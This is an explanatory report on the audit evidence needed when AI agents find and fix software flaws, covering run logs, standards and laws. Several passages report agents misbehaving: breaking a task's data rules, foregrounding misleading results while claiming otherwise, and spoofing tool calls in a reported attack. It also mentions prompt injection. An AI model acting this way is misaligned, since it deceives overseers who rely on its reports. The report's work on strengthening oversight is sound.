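# Audit evidence for AI agents that find and fix software flaws

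## What an auditor has to establish when AI agents change software

Audit evidence for AI agents is the set of records that lets someone who was not present work out what an agent did to a piece of software, what instructions it had, who approved the result and whether the fix worked. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by operating other programs. Companies and open-source projects now let agents search their code for security flaws, write corrections and submit them for approval. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, repeat the figure but caution that it is not an industry consensus.

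The auditor may come from an accounting firm, a customer, a regulator or another department of the company being audited. The audit usually takes place months after the change, when the people involved remember little about it and the agent has no memory of it.

### The agent and the software around it

A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point to two properties that matter as much to an auditor as to the economists they write for. First, the same input can give different outputs. Second, the model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, because using it does not change its parameters.

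Tool calls turn such a model into an agent. The model writes a request in a prescribed format, naming an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and its arguments. An ordinary program called the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also assembles the prompt, including standing instructions and tool descriptions, and applies the permissions that the user has granted. The model usually runs on a provider's servers and acts on the code only through tool calls that the harness carries out, so the harness is the obvious place to keep a record. That record can still be incomplete, because one call can start a script that does far more than the call specifies.

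The vocabulary is not settled. "Harness" is also an older word for a suite of tests, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes. A run is one execution of an agent from start to stop, and the run log is the time-ordered record of its prompts, replies, tool calls and results. In many products, "session" means the run, but in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted agent service, it means the log. An auditor who asks two suppliers for "the session" may therefore get different things.

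An auditor has to establish the agent's full configuration, not just which model it used. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools the agent has, how much of the earlier text it still sees and when it stops, even if the model stays the same. The auditor therefore needs a configuration manifest, which is a versioned list of the model, prompts, tools, permissions and harness version in force for a run.

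### From a reported flaw to a release

In an invented example, a web application lets users download files from one folder. Its download handler builds the file's location from the name in the user's request. The project receives a report that a name beginning with "../" (one folder up) makes the handler return files from elsewhere on the server, a flaw known as path traversal. The project files the report as F-204, and from then on it counts as a finding, whether or not anybody has confirmed it. Confirmation comes from a reproducer, a self-contained test that sends such a request to a named version of the code and gets a file it should not get.

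Still in the invented case, a maintainer starts agent run R-3118 under configuration C-57. The agent reads the handler, adds a check that refuses any location outside the folder, and runs the tests. The change then enters version control, which keeps every past state of the project's code. Each saved change is called a commit and has an author, a date, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. Git, the most widely used version control system, computes a commit's identifier from its content, so an altered commit has a different identifier.

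A commit on the agent's own copy affects nobody yet. Pull request 881 proposes adding it to the main code and stays open while automatic checks run and a reviewer reads the change, then approves it or asks for changes. Merging adds the change to the main code, from which the project later builds and publishes release 4.2.1. Users still have the flaw until they install that release.

### Why the usual evidence gives way

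None of these steps is new, but Kainan and Hershman complain that the controls around them are designed for a person who stays with the change. A commit has an author, a reviewer can question that author, and a hosting platform can block a merge until somebody approves it. If a programmer had fixed the invented F-204, an auditor could ask her why she put the check in the handler and whether she had looked for the same mistake elsewhere.

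Once run R-3118 has ended, an auditor cannot question the agent that carried it out. A new run with the same model will produce a fluent answer, but the model has no memory of R-3118. It can only read the records it is given, so its answer is no stronger as evidence than those records.

An auditor cannot recover the original run by running the task again. In theory, a model repeats its output exactly when operators set its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses its output, to zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested this on 60,000 recorded attempts at programming tasks, from ten repetitions of each setting. The spread in success rates did not shrink at zero, and for one model it grew from 0.7% to 1.2%. A changed phrase in a plan can lead to a different tool call, then a different edit, then a different outcome for the pull request. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes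 these layers. If the agent read a live database or file system that has since changed, the repeated run will also have different inputs.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much identical runs can differ. Six pairings of an agent with a model each tried 52 times to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, with the same data, prompt and budget every time. Each result's score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the median pairing, the scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores.

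A smaller count in the same study should worry an auditor more. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, including the seven with the highest scores, so a good result was not evidence that the agent had followed its instructions. Because only about 3% of runs broke the rules, repeating a run once would most likely have produced no violation, and that would not have shown whether the original run had broken them. The task was machine learning rather than security repair, so the rate may be different there, but I see no reason why the same reasoning wouldn't apply.

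Rerunning an agent can show its tendencies. Gunsilius and colleagues, for example, reran agents thousands of times on parts of a data set to estimate how strongly the results the agents saw influenced their choice of analysis. But an auditor can establish what happened in a particular run only from a record made at the time.

Kainan and Hershman observe that a commit does not identify the agent system behind it, which includes the model, harness, tools and outside servers. A prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), a malicious tool, an unapproved model or a bypassed approval can each alter the outcome without leaving a trace in the changed lines. Some harnesses add the model's name to the commit message, but this is free text that anyone who can write a commit can leave out or make up.

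### What makes evidence good

Auditors already have a vocabulary for judging records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence for auditors of companies listed in the United States. It covers financial statements and the controls behind them, so an audit of security patches will often apply it by analogy. Other standard-setters use much the same terms. New Zealand's XRB (2026) defines the quality of evidence almost word for word as the PCAOB does. In August, IAASB (2026), the board that writes the International Standards on Auditing, proposed a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records. It is taking comments until 15 December.

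AS 1105 defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management's assertions. The standard distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality.

*Sufficiency* is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk is higher and less where the evidence is better, but a larger quantity never makes up for poor quality. For example, closing messages from fifty agent runs are no better as evidence about tests than a closing message from one run.

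*Relevance* is the relation between the evidence and what the auditor wants to establish, and it depends partly on timing and level of detail. In the invented case, a test result from before the last edit to the handler is a good record of the earlier code, but the auditor needs evidence about the edited code.

*Reliability* depends on where the evidence comes from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB gives four general rules. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from an internal one. Information from the company's own systems is more reliable when the controls over those systems work. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through others, and originals are more reliable than copies.

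For information that the company produces, which includes nearly every run log, the auditor must also test *accuracy* and *completeness*, or test the controls that secure them, and judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. Accuracy means that each entry is right. Completeness means that no log is missing, which is harder to test. An auditor who traces each run log to its commit will find logs with no matching commit, but will miss merged changes that have no log. To find those, the auditor has to start from the full list of merged changes, the population, and ask for the log behind each.

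### Why the agent's own summary ranks low

Suppose that the invented run R-3118 ends with a message from the agent saying that it found the faulty line and added a check, and that all tests passed. The model generated that message like all its output, one token at a time from the text before it. This process doesn't guarantee that the words "all tests passed" match what the test program returned. The harness's entry for the tool call, however, contains the command and its actual output. If the tests also ran on a separate server, that server has a result that the agent did not write.

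The closest equivalent in AS 1105 to an agent's account is inquiry, which means asking people questions. The PCAOB accepts inquiry as a procedure, but says that inquiry of company personnel, by itself, cannot support a conclusion that a control works. An agent's account can hardly deserve more weight, since nobody can hold the agent to what it says.

Some direct evidence shows that such accounts mislead, though it comes from statistics rather than security. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling finding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol led with a statistically significant result in 88 of 100 reports. In all 88 it had corrected for the number of tests it tried, but only a quarter gave the corrected figure within the first 800 characters, so a reader who stopped at the opening would usually have missed it. In other trials, agents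 favoured results that looked good while claiming not to.

*What makes a harness a harness* recommends using ordinary code to compare what the agent claims with the real state of the system. The value of that comparison depends on who could write to the record used for it. A log file in the agent's working folder is little better than the agent's own summary, since the agent can edit both. Anthropic keeps the session log outside both the harness and the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model's code runs. Its stated reason is recovery after a crash, but the separation helps an auditor just as much. However, the harness still writes the entries, and the operator still controls the harness. Transcripts can also contain false calls. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face found tool-call spoofing in roughly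 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. When an important conclusion depends on one call, the auditor should look for a trace of that call in the system that received it.

The summary is still worth keeping because the auditor can use it to decide what to check. If it contradicts the log, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the difference before relying on either.

### Two meanings of "chain of custody"

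People who work on software flaws can mean two things by "chain of custody", and a company can have one without the other.

One is traceability, the ability to follow a flaw through linked records from the first report to the released fix, and back again. In the invented case, an auditor can start at release 4.2.1 and work back through pull request 881 and run R-3118 to F-204. The other is custody, which, as with police evidence, means who has held a record since its creation and who could have changed it. If every link from 4.2.1 back to F-204 is in place, but the log of R-3118 spent five months in a folder that the whole development team could edit, traceability is complete but custody is poor. A log that went straight into storage nobody can alter has excellent custody, but it can't help explain pull request 881 if none of its entries mentions a commit.

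One paragraph of AS 1105 sets something close to a custody requirement for electronic information that a company received from outside and passes on to the auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). The same requirement would clearly suit a model provider's usage records that the auditor gets from the company that ran the agent.

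Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software vendor JFrog and propose their own signed record format, concede that a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced a payload and that nobody has changed it since. The payload may still be false or leave out important information.

### Auditability comes before auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability. Auditing means reconstructing what happened and judging it. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to succeed. The company determines whether the system is auditable when it sets up its agents, and an auditor cannot make it auditable afterwards.

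The flight-delay experiment shows how easily records can end up incomplete. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, and published every delivered program. But the hosting services chose which build of a model to run under a given name, and the researchers have no record of that choice. An auditor of their runs could only ask the hosts which builds they used.

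The records of a flaw's repair have to cover eight links. Verification comes after the merge because the merged code may differ from the code the agent tested, although a careful project will also run the reproducer earlier.

| Link | Question | Record that answers it (identifiers from the invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Who reported the flaw, when, and in which version of the code? | The original report, with its identifier (F-204), date, source and affected version |
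| Triage | Is the flaw real, how serious is it, and who decided to fix it? | The reproducer's result on the affected version, and the decision with a name and a date |
| Run | What did the agent do, and with which model, prompts, tools and permissions? | The run log (R-3118) and the configuration manifest (C-57) |
| Patch | Which lines changed, and did that run produce them? | The commit, and an entry that ties its identifier to the run log |
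| Review | Who examined the change, which version of it did they read, and did they approve it? | The review entries on the pull request (881), each with the identifier of the commit under review |
| Merge | Did the approved change, and nothing else, enter the main code? | The hosting platform's merge event, with the resulting commit and the results of the required checks |
| Verification | Is the flaw gone, and do ordinary downloads still work? | The reproducer's results before and after the fix, and the regular test results on the merged code |
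| Release | Which version first brought the fix to users? | The build record of the release (4.2.1), with the commit behind it |

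## What laws and audit standards ask for

Before collecting any records, an auditor chooses the criteria to measure a company against. These can come from a law, a published standard, a contract or the company's own rules. The same run logs can satisfy one set of criteria and fail another, so an auditor who collected the logs first could be tempted to pick criteria that the logs already meet.

The auditor and the client agree on which systems and which period the audit covers. The auditor then turns each criterion into a test that can be applied to a single change. The test specifies which record should exist, where it should be, and what counts as an exception (a sampled item for which a required record or control is missing or wrong). In the invented case, suppose the company behind the download application has promised its customers that someone other than the author approves every change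 before it merges. The auditor samples pull request 881 from the year's list of merged changes and looks for an approval dated before the merge. An approval dated the day after the merge is an exception, regardless of the quality of the patch.

### SOC 2 and the control of changes

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant reports on a service company's controls, using the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. No general law requires a software company to have the examination, but business customers often insist on it.

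Criterion CC8.1 matters most for an agent's patch. It requires a company to authorise, develop, document, test, approve and implement changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Below each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", which describe what a good control would usually take into account. The AICPA revised these points in 2022 but did not change the criteria (EY, 2022). According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the revised points stress that nobody should approve or test their own work, and that a company should promptly identify, test, approve and verify patches. A company does not need a control for every point as long as its controls materially meet the criterion, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

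For the invented example F-204, an auditor working from CC8.1 would want to see the decision to fix the flaw, the test results, the approval of pull request 881 and proof that the approved change went into release 4.2.1. If a second agent gave that approval, the auditor would also have to decide whether that agent was independent of the first.

CC8.1 does not require a run log. A company could meet it with a ticket, a test report and a review, and have no record of what the agent did in between. CC8.1 also sets no retention period. But many SOC 2 reports are "type 2", in which the auditor tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often a year. The company therefore has to keep the records until the auditor has drawn and tested the sample.

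### Whether the existing criteria are enough for AI

None of the SOC 2 criteria now in force is specific to AI. The AICPA published a draft revision in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) summarises the draft, which adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from), training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and automated decisions. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

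The AICPA is seeking comments on proposed updates to the separate criteria for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents, which does not change the SOC 2 criteria. The partners, who sell the certification, claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

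Baker Tilly and Schellman, two audit firms that sell this kind of work, differ on how much of it is necessary. Baker Tilly fits AI risks into the existing criteria because those are based on COSO, a general framework for internal control. COSO's components, such as risk assessment, do not depend on any particular technology. The AICPA took much the same approach in 2022, when it responded to new technological threats by adding points of focus but no criteria. Schellman considers some AI risks to be outside a company's current SOC 2 categories. It suggests an extended "SOC 2+" report that adds tests of controls from ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

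Baker Tilly's view mostly holds for software repair. If nobody approved the invented pull request 881, an auditor can already report an exception under CC8.1, even though a model wrote the patch. But CC8.1 is worded too generally to settle how much evidence is enough. One auditor may accept the review alone, while another also wants the run log and the configuration manifest, and both can rely on CC8.1. New points of focus on prompt manipulation would strengthen the second auditor's case. But Umesh's list doesn't cover recording an agent's actions or linking them to a change, so the AICPA's revision may well not resolve this disagreement. A company would do better to agree on the evidence with its auditor before the audit period begins.

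### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls the AI it develops or uses. Adoption is voluntary, and an outside body can certify an organisation's management system.

The organisation largely sets its own criteria. It assesses its AI risks, selects controls and compares them with the standard's Annex A, which has 38 controls by Schellman's count. It must then justify each inclusion and omission in a "statement of applicability". An organisation that adopts control A.6.2.8, on event logs, decides at which stages of an AI system's life to log events, but must log them at least while the system is in use. The standard does not specify which fields the logs must contain or how long to retain them, and Kainan and Hershman note that it does not specify a log of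 an agent's session.

An auditor should therefore read the statement of applicability before asking for logs. If the invented company had left out A.6.2.8, the auditor would first examine its reasons. A certificate covers the management system as a whole, so a customer cannot tell from it whether anybody approved pull request 881.

### Standards that describe the log entry

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes into more detail in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The catalogue binds federal agencies. It reaches contractors and cloud suppliers through their contracts and authorisations, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. Its AU family deals with audit records:

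- AU-2 requires the organisation to choose which types of event to log, and to explain why they are enough for investigating an incident afterwards.
- AU-3 requires each record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, and which people, programs or objects the event involved.
- AU-9 requires protection of the records and the logging tools against unauthorised access, modification and deletion.
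- AU-10, which NIST assigns only to high-impact systems, requires evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed a given action.
- AU-11 requires the organisation to keep the records for a period that it sets itself.
- AU-12 requires the system to generate records for the events chosen under AU-2.

Under AU-3, the log entry for the edit in the invented run R-3118 would include the time, the machine, the harness's account, the path of the handler file and the result. It would not necessarily include the prompt that led to the edit. The AU family also does not cover approval or testing of the fix, which fall under two other controls in the catalogue, CM-3 on configuration changes and SI-2 on flaw remediation. An auditor who used only the AU family as criteria would therefore miss both.

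The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and is voluntary unless a contract makes it binding. Chapter C12 of version 1.0 covers monitoring and logging, and Kainan and Hershman quote two of its requirements. Under 12.1.1, an assessor verifies that logs of AI interactions contain session context and AI-specific measurements. Under 12.4.2, logs of security-critical actions that the system initiates must include the approver, time, parameters and decision. If the invented agent had asked to merge its own patch, 12.4.2 would require a record of who allowed it.

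An earlier draft of the chapter was more specific about the fields. Its Japanese edition, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, lists fields including a session identifier, the model version, the system prompt version and a hash of the input. It also requires access controls, backups and a suitable retention policy, but doesn't specify a retention period. By default, the draft excludes the text of prompts and responses from the log to protect passwords and personal data. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a prompt kept elsewhere is the right one, but can't work out the agent's instructions from the hash alone. The final wording of 12.1.1 neither requires nor excludes the full text.

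### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so notes written afterwards are not enough. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists three purposes for the logs. They must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The Act prescribes no log format and lists minimum fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces.

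The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control. Article 19 covers the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Article 26 covers the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the provider hosts the system, the deployer may control few of the logs, so an auditor may have to approach both. Article 13 also requires the provider to document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs, and the auditor should ask for that document.

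None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, as Kainan and Hershman explain. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Help Net Security article predates the amendment and gives the original date of 2 August 2026.

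Even then, the Act's logging rules will often not apply to a coding agent. Annex III does not list software development as such. Help Net Security tells developers that their agent is probably high-risk, but its examples are agents that score credit applications, filter job applications or triage emergency calls. If the invented company used its agent to repair a credit-scoring system, the scoring system would be high-risk, but Kainan and Hershman point out that the rules for such a system do not automatically cover the tool that developed it. The repair could still matter under the Act, because a large enough change may count as a substantial modification of the scoring system.

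Two draft standards are meant to fill in the technical detail. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that covers logging and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international draft on AI system logging that had reached the Draft International Standard stage. According to Help Net Security, neither was complete in April 2026. A company can use them as guidance, but following a draft does not give it the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a finished European standard once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

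Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs. A Help Net Security article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could alter it unnoticed, because AS 1105 also gives weight to the controls around a log. The article's writer is building a tool that signs log entries.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but not of every company that uses an agent to repair software.

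### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to affect the repair of the invented flaw F-204, because it regulates the product and applies whether a person or an agent makes the repair. It binds manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU. The manufacturer's duties do not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties.

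From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must document its product's vulnerabilities and components, including a machine-readable list of components (a software bill of materials). It must remedy vulnerabilities without delay, test the product's security regularly and publish information about a flaw once it has released the fix. These duties last for the support period, normally at least five years. The manufacturer must also keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on the market, or for the support period if that is longer. The documentation includes test reports and a description of how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, but the Act does not specify a log of agent sessions.

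The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the product's security to both the responsible national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within one month after the 72-hour notification.

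Suppose the manufacturer in the invented case learns at nine on a Monday morning that attackers are exploiting F-204. It has to send the warning by nine on Tuesday and the notification by nine on Thursday. If release 4.2.1 comes out on the 10th of the month, the final report is due by the 24th. If nobody has exploited F-204, Article 14 doesn't require a report, but the manufacturer still has to fix the flaw.

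The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware. If an agent finds traces of an attack at 2 a.m. and an engineer reads its message at 9 a.m., seven hours are in dispute. The Act does not mention agents, so the manufacturer needs a record of both times. An agent can also cause an incident. An incident is severe if, among other things, it has led or could lead to malicious code in the product, and a prompt injection that puts such code into a release could meet that definition.

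### How long to keep the records

The only fixed minimum for keeping logs in any of these texts is six months, which is too short for an annual audit. Suppose the invented run R-3118 took place on 15 January, the audit covers the calendar year, and the auditor draws the sample the following February. A system that deletes logs after six months would have deleted its log in July. For a yearly audit, a company should keep run logs for the whole audit period plus the time the auditor needs to finish, which is well over a year. If data protection law requires the company to delete personal data sooner, it has to plan for that separately.

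### No rule requires a link to the commit

None of these texts requires a company to link a run log to a commit. Kainan and Hershman reach this conclusion for the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AISVS. They have an interest in it because their own format supplies the link, but the wording of the texts supports them. CC8.1 and the AU family do not require the link either. The closest provision is an optional extension of AU-10, which binds information to the identity of whoever produced it. This identifies who produced a commit but does not connect the commit to the run log.

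So the company has to make the link one of its own criteria, for example through a rule that every merged change from an agent is labeled with its run and that the run log includes the commit. If the auditor agrees to use that rule, they can report a missing link as an exception. Without such a rule, they can only remark that the link would have been useful.

In the table, "change logs" means records of changes to an agent's prompts, models, tools and permissions. "No" means the row's provision does not specifically require the record.

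| Requirement | Run logs | Change logs | Review decisions | Verification records | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | No | Yes, if the agent is part of the system under examination | Approval of changes | Test results for changes | Under other criteria (CC7.3 to CC7.5) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Event logs, if the organisation selects the control | Control of planned changes, in no set format | No | Tests of the AI system itself, if selected | Plan for telling users about incidents, if selected |
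| NIST SP 800-53, AU family | Events that the organisation chooses | Only if it chooses these events | Only if it chooses these events | No (SI-2 covers tests of fixes) | Logs to support an investigation |
| OWASP AISVS, 12.1.1 and 12.4.2 | AI interactions, with session context | No | Approver, time, parameters and decision for critical actions | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (high-risk systems only) | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Events that help identify a substantial modification | No | No | Events that help identify risks |
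| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | No | No | Security tests, and records of vulnerabilities | Reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and at the end |

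## Run logs and tool-call records

The laws and standards let the company decide most of what a run log contains. Three published proposals are more detailed, though none is a finished standard.

Kainan and Hershman describe a session log for coding agents, with one file per run. Each file begins with a few facts about the agent, followed by a list of events in time order. They do not report anyone using the format in practice, and their sample logs are illustrations rather than recordings of real runs. Their employer, JFrog, sells products that could store such logs.

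OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes conventions that developers can use to record what AI agents do. Two of its documents cover this, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The basic record in both is the span, which describes one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, the conventions have moved to their own repository but still have the status "Development". Field names may therefore change, so an auditor needs to know which version a company's software follows.

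*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for auditors from the start. Sharif submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards but accepts drafts from anyone. The draft expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Another IETF draft proposes audit records that several systems write separately and that together link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

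### Fields that identify the run

A run log needs an identifier unique to that run. OpenTelemetry's nearest equivalent identifies a conversation, which can contain more than one run, for example when a developer returns to it the next day and starts another.

An agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, which has its own run and log. In Kainan and Hershman's format, the second log has a field that can identify the first as its parent. An auditor with only the parent's log can't tell from this field whether any child runs exist, and has to search all the other logs for the parent's identifier. Sharif puts the link in the parent's log, which must identify the child run whenever an agent splits its work into parallel paths. The auditor then knows to ask for the child's log if it is missing. A company would do well to record the link in both logs.

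The log should also identify the person or trigger that started the run. Kainan and Hershman's session log has no field for this, and they name an accountable owner only in the signed statement that links finished work to its logs. Sharif includes an optional field for the type of trigger, such as manual or scheduled, but none for the person. A TinyFish commentary criticises OpenTelemetry for a similar gap, because its fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it. For a manual run, the company should add the account of the person who started it, and for a scheduled run, the schedule and the person who set it up.

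The agent's identity consists of a stable identifier, a name and a version. Kainan and Hershman make these optional but require the harness's name and version, which is sensible because a harness update can change so much. The rest of the configuration belongs in the manifest, so the log only has to include the manifest's identifier, which is C-57 in the invented case.

The log needs separate entries for the model the harness requested and the model that responded, because the provider may choose the exact build. OpenTelemetry has a field for each. The responding model's name normally comes from the provider's reply, so it is the provider's own claim. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider can be wrong, since several companies offer models through the same type of interface and some only forward requests.

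### Events and tool calls

Kainan and Hershman give every event an identifier, a type and a time. The main types are a prompt, a piece of reasoning, a tool call, a finished tool call and a reply. Sharif also requires that each record name the one before it and that times never run backwards. After a crash, the resumed agent's log must contain an error record that marks the gap. If a run stops without a closing record, the monitoring system should add one and label the run as failed. In any log format, an auditor can treat a missing end event as a sign that other records may be missing too.

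Each tool call needs two log events, one before the action and one after, because the call can hang or fail in between. In Kainan and Hershman's format, the two events share an identifier. The first holds the arguments, such as the exact command, and the second holds the result. For a file edit, the second can instead hold a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's content does.

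The permission decision comes between the request and the action. Kainan and Hershman have no field for it, and neither does OpenTelemetry. Sharif covers it at length because a log written afterwards can contain the word "denied" without showing that any check took place before the action. In the draft, every record therefore carries a label for whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, and the recorder must write a refusal before the action. In a record written before the action, the outcome "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so an auditor who counts these records as completed actions will count too many.

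The log should also show whether a standing rule or a person gave each permission. A rule that allows all edits in one folder is weaker evidence of oversight than a person's decision about one command.

The three proposals differ most on how to handle the text of the arguments and results. Kainan and Hershman want the log to be as complete as the harness can make it. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, replies, arguments and results unless the company turns them on, because they can be large and may contain sensitive information. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, with separate access rights, and putting a reference in the span. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and allows only their digests, which can be used to check a text but not to recover it. Companies may still keep the raw text in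 a separate system, under the same record identifier.

For software repair, storing tool-call arguments separately is worth the extra work because they describe what the agent did more directly than any other part of the log. A company can restrict who reads them and remove passwords before storing them.

Monitoring systems often save money by keeping only a sample of their spans, which are records of individual operations. A sample is enough to measure speed, but it can't show that no call is missing. OpenTelemetry also lets software shorten or filter messages, so an auditor should ask for both the sampling settings and the message settings.

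The auditor has to read a tool call's result as well as its error field. OpenTelemetry requires an error type if an operation ended in an error, and Sharif distinguishes failure, timeout and refusal. But a test program that runs normally and reports three failed tests may count as a successful tool call.

| Field | Kainan and Hershman | OpenTelemetry | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Required | Conversation identifier, if available | Required |
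| Parent run | Optional, in the child's log | Through the parent span | In the parent's log, when a run splits |
| Person or trigger | No | No | Kind of trigger, optional |
| Agent identity | Optional | If available | Required |
| Model requested | Optional | If available | No |
| Model actually used | Optional | Recommended | Optional |
| Harness version | Required | No separate field | No separate field |
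| Order and times | Required | Start and end of each span | Required |
| Tool arguments | In the event before the call | Off by default | Digest only |
| Permission decision | No | No | In the record before the action |
| Result | In the event after the call | Off by default | Digest and outcome |
| Error | No separate field | Type of error | Outcome, with a separate error record |

Kainan and Hershman's sample log is good practice for checking entries against each other. The run takes place on 8 April 2026, but the name of the model that answered ends in the date 1 July 2026. The agent asks to read the development guidelines, but no event contains the result, so the log can't establish that the agent received them. The agent claims in its reply that it added the code, but the digest logged after it writes the new file is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The log also names a commit created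 almost nineteen minutes after the run ended, so a person or program must have added to the log later. These problems don't matter in an illustration, but each would need an explanation in a real log.

### Four places to capture a call

The harness is the richest source. A company can collect the prompts, replies and tool calls by copying the harness's own transcript or by attaching a hook, a small program that the harness starts at set moments, such as before each tool call. Hooks that run before a tool call can also record requests that the harness then refuses, which leave no trace in any outside system. A hook misses everything a command does after it starts, and every run in a harness where nobody installed the hook. Kainan and Hershman want the log store to be out of reach of the agent's tools, so that the agent can't rewrite its transcript.

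A proxy is a program on the network path between the harness and the model, or between the harness and its tools. It works without support from the harness. Because a model has no memory, the harness often sends the whole conversation so far with every request, so a proxy in front of the model also captures the results of commands that ran locally. But it captures only what the harness reported, which doesn't confirm that the commands ran. It misses traffic that takes another route and any result that arrives after the last request to the model. If the provider stores the conversation on its own servers, each request may contain only the newest part. Approvals that a developer gives on screen don't pass through the proxy unless the harness includes them in a request to the model.

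Some tools run on their own server, such as a ticket system that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside programs. A log on that server covers calls from every harness that uses it, including those without hooks, and records the arguments the server received and the results it sent. It doesn't cover the prompt, the agent's other tools or calls that the harness refused. Unless the harness passes on a run identifier, the server's operator may not be able to tell which run a call came from.

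The system that the agent changes, such as a code repository or database, usually has its own log. This log records a change whether it came from a tool call, a script that the call started, or a person, so it is the best check on whether the agent's run log is complete. However, it doesn't show why anyone made the change, often omits reads, and identifies only the account. If agents and developers share an account, the auditor can't tell their actions apart, so each agent should have its own account, ideally with a new credential for every run.

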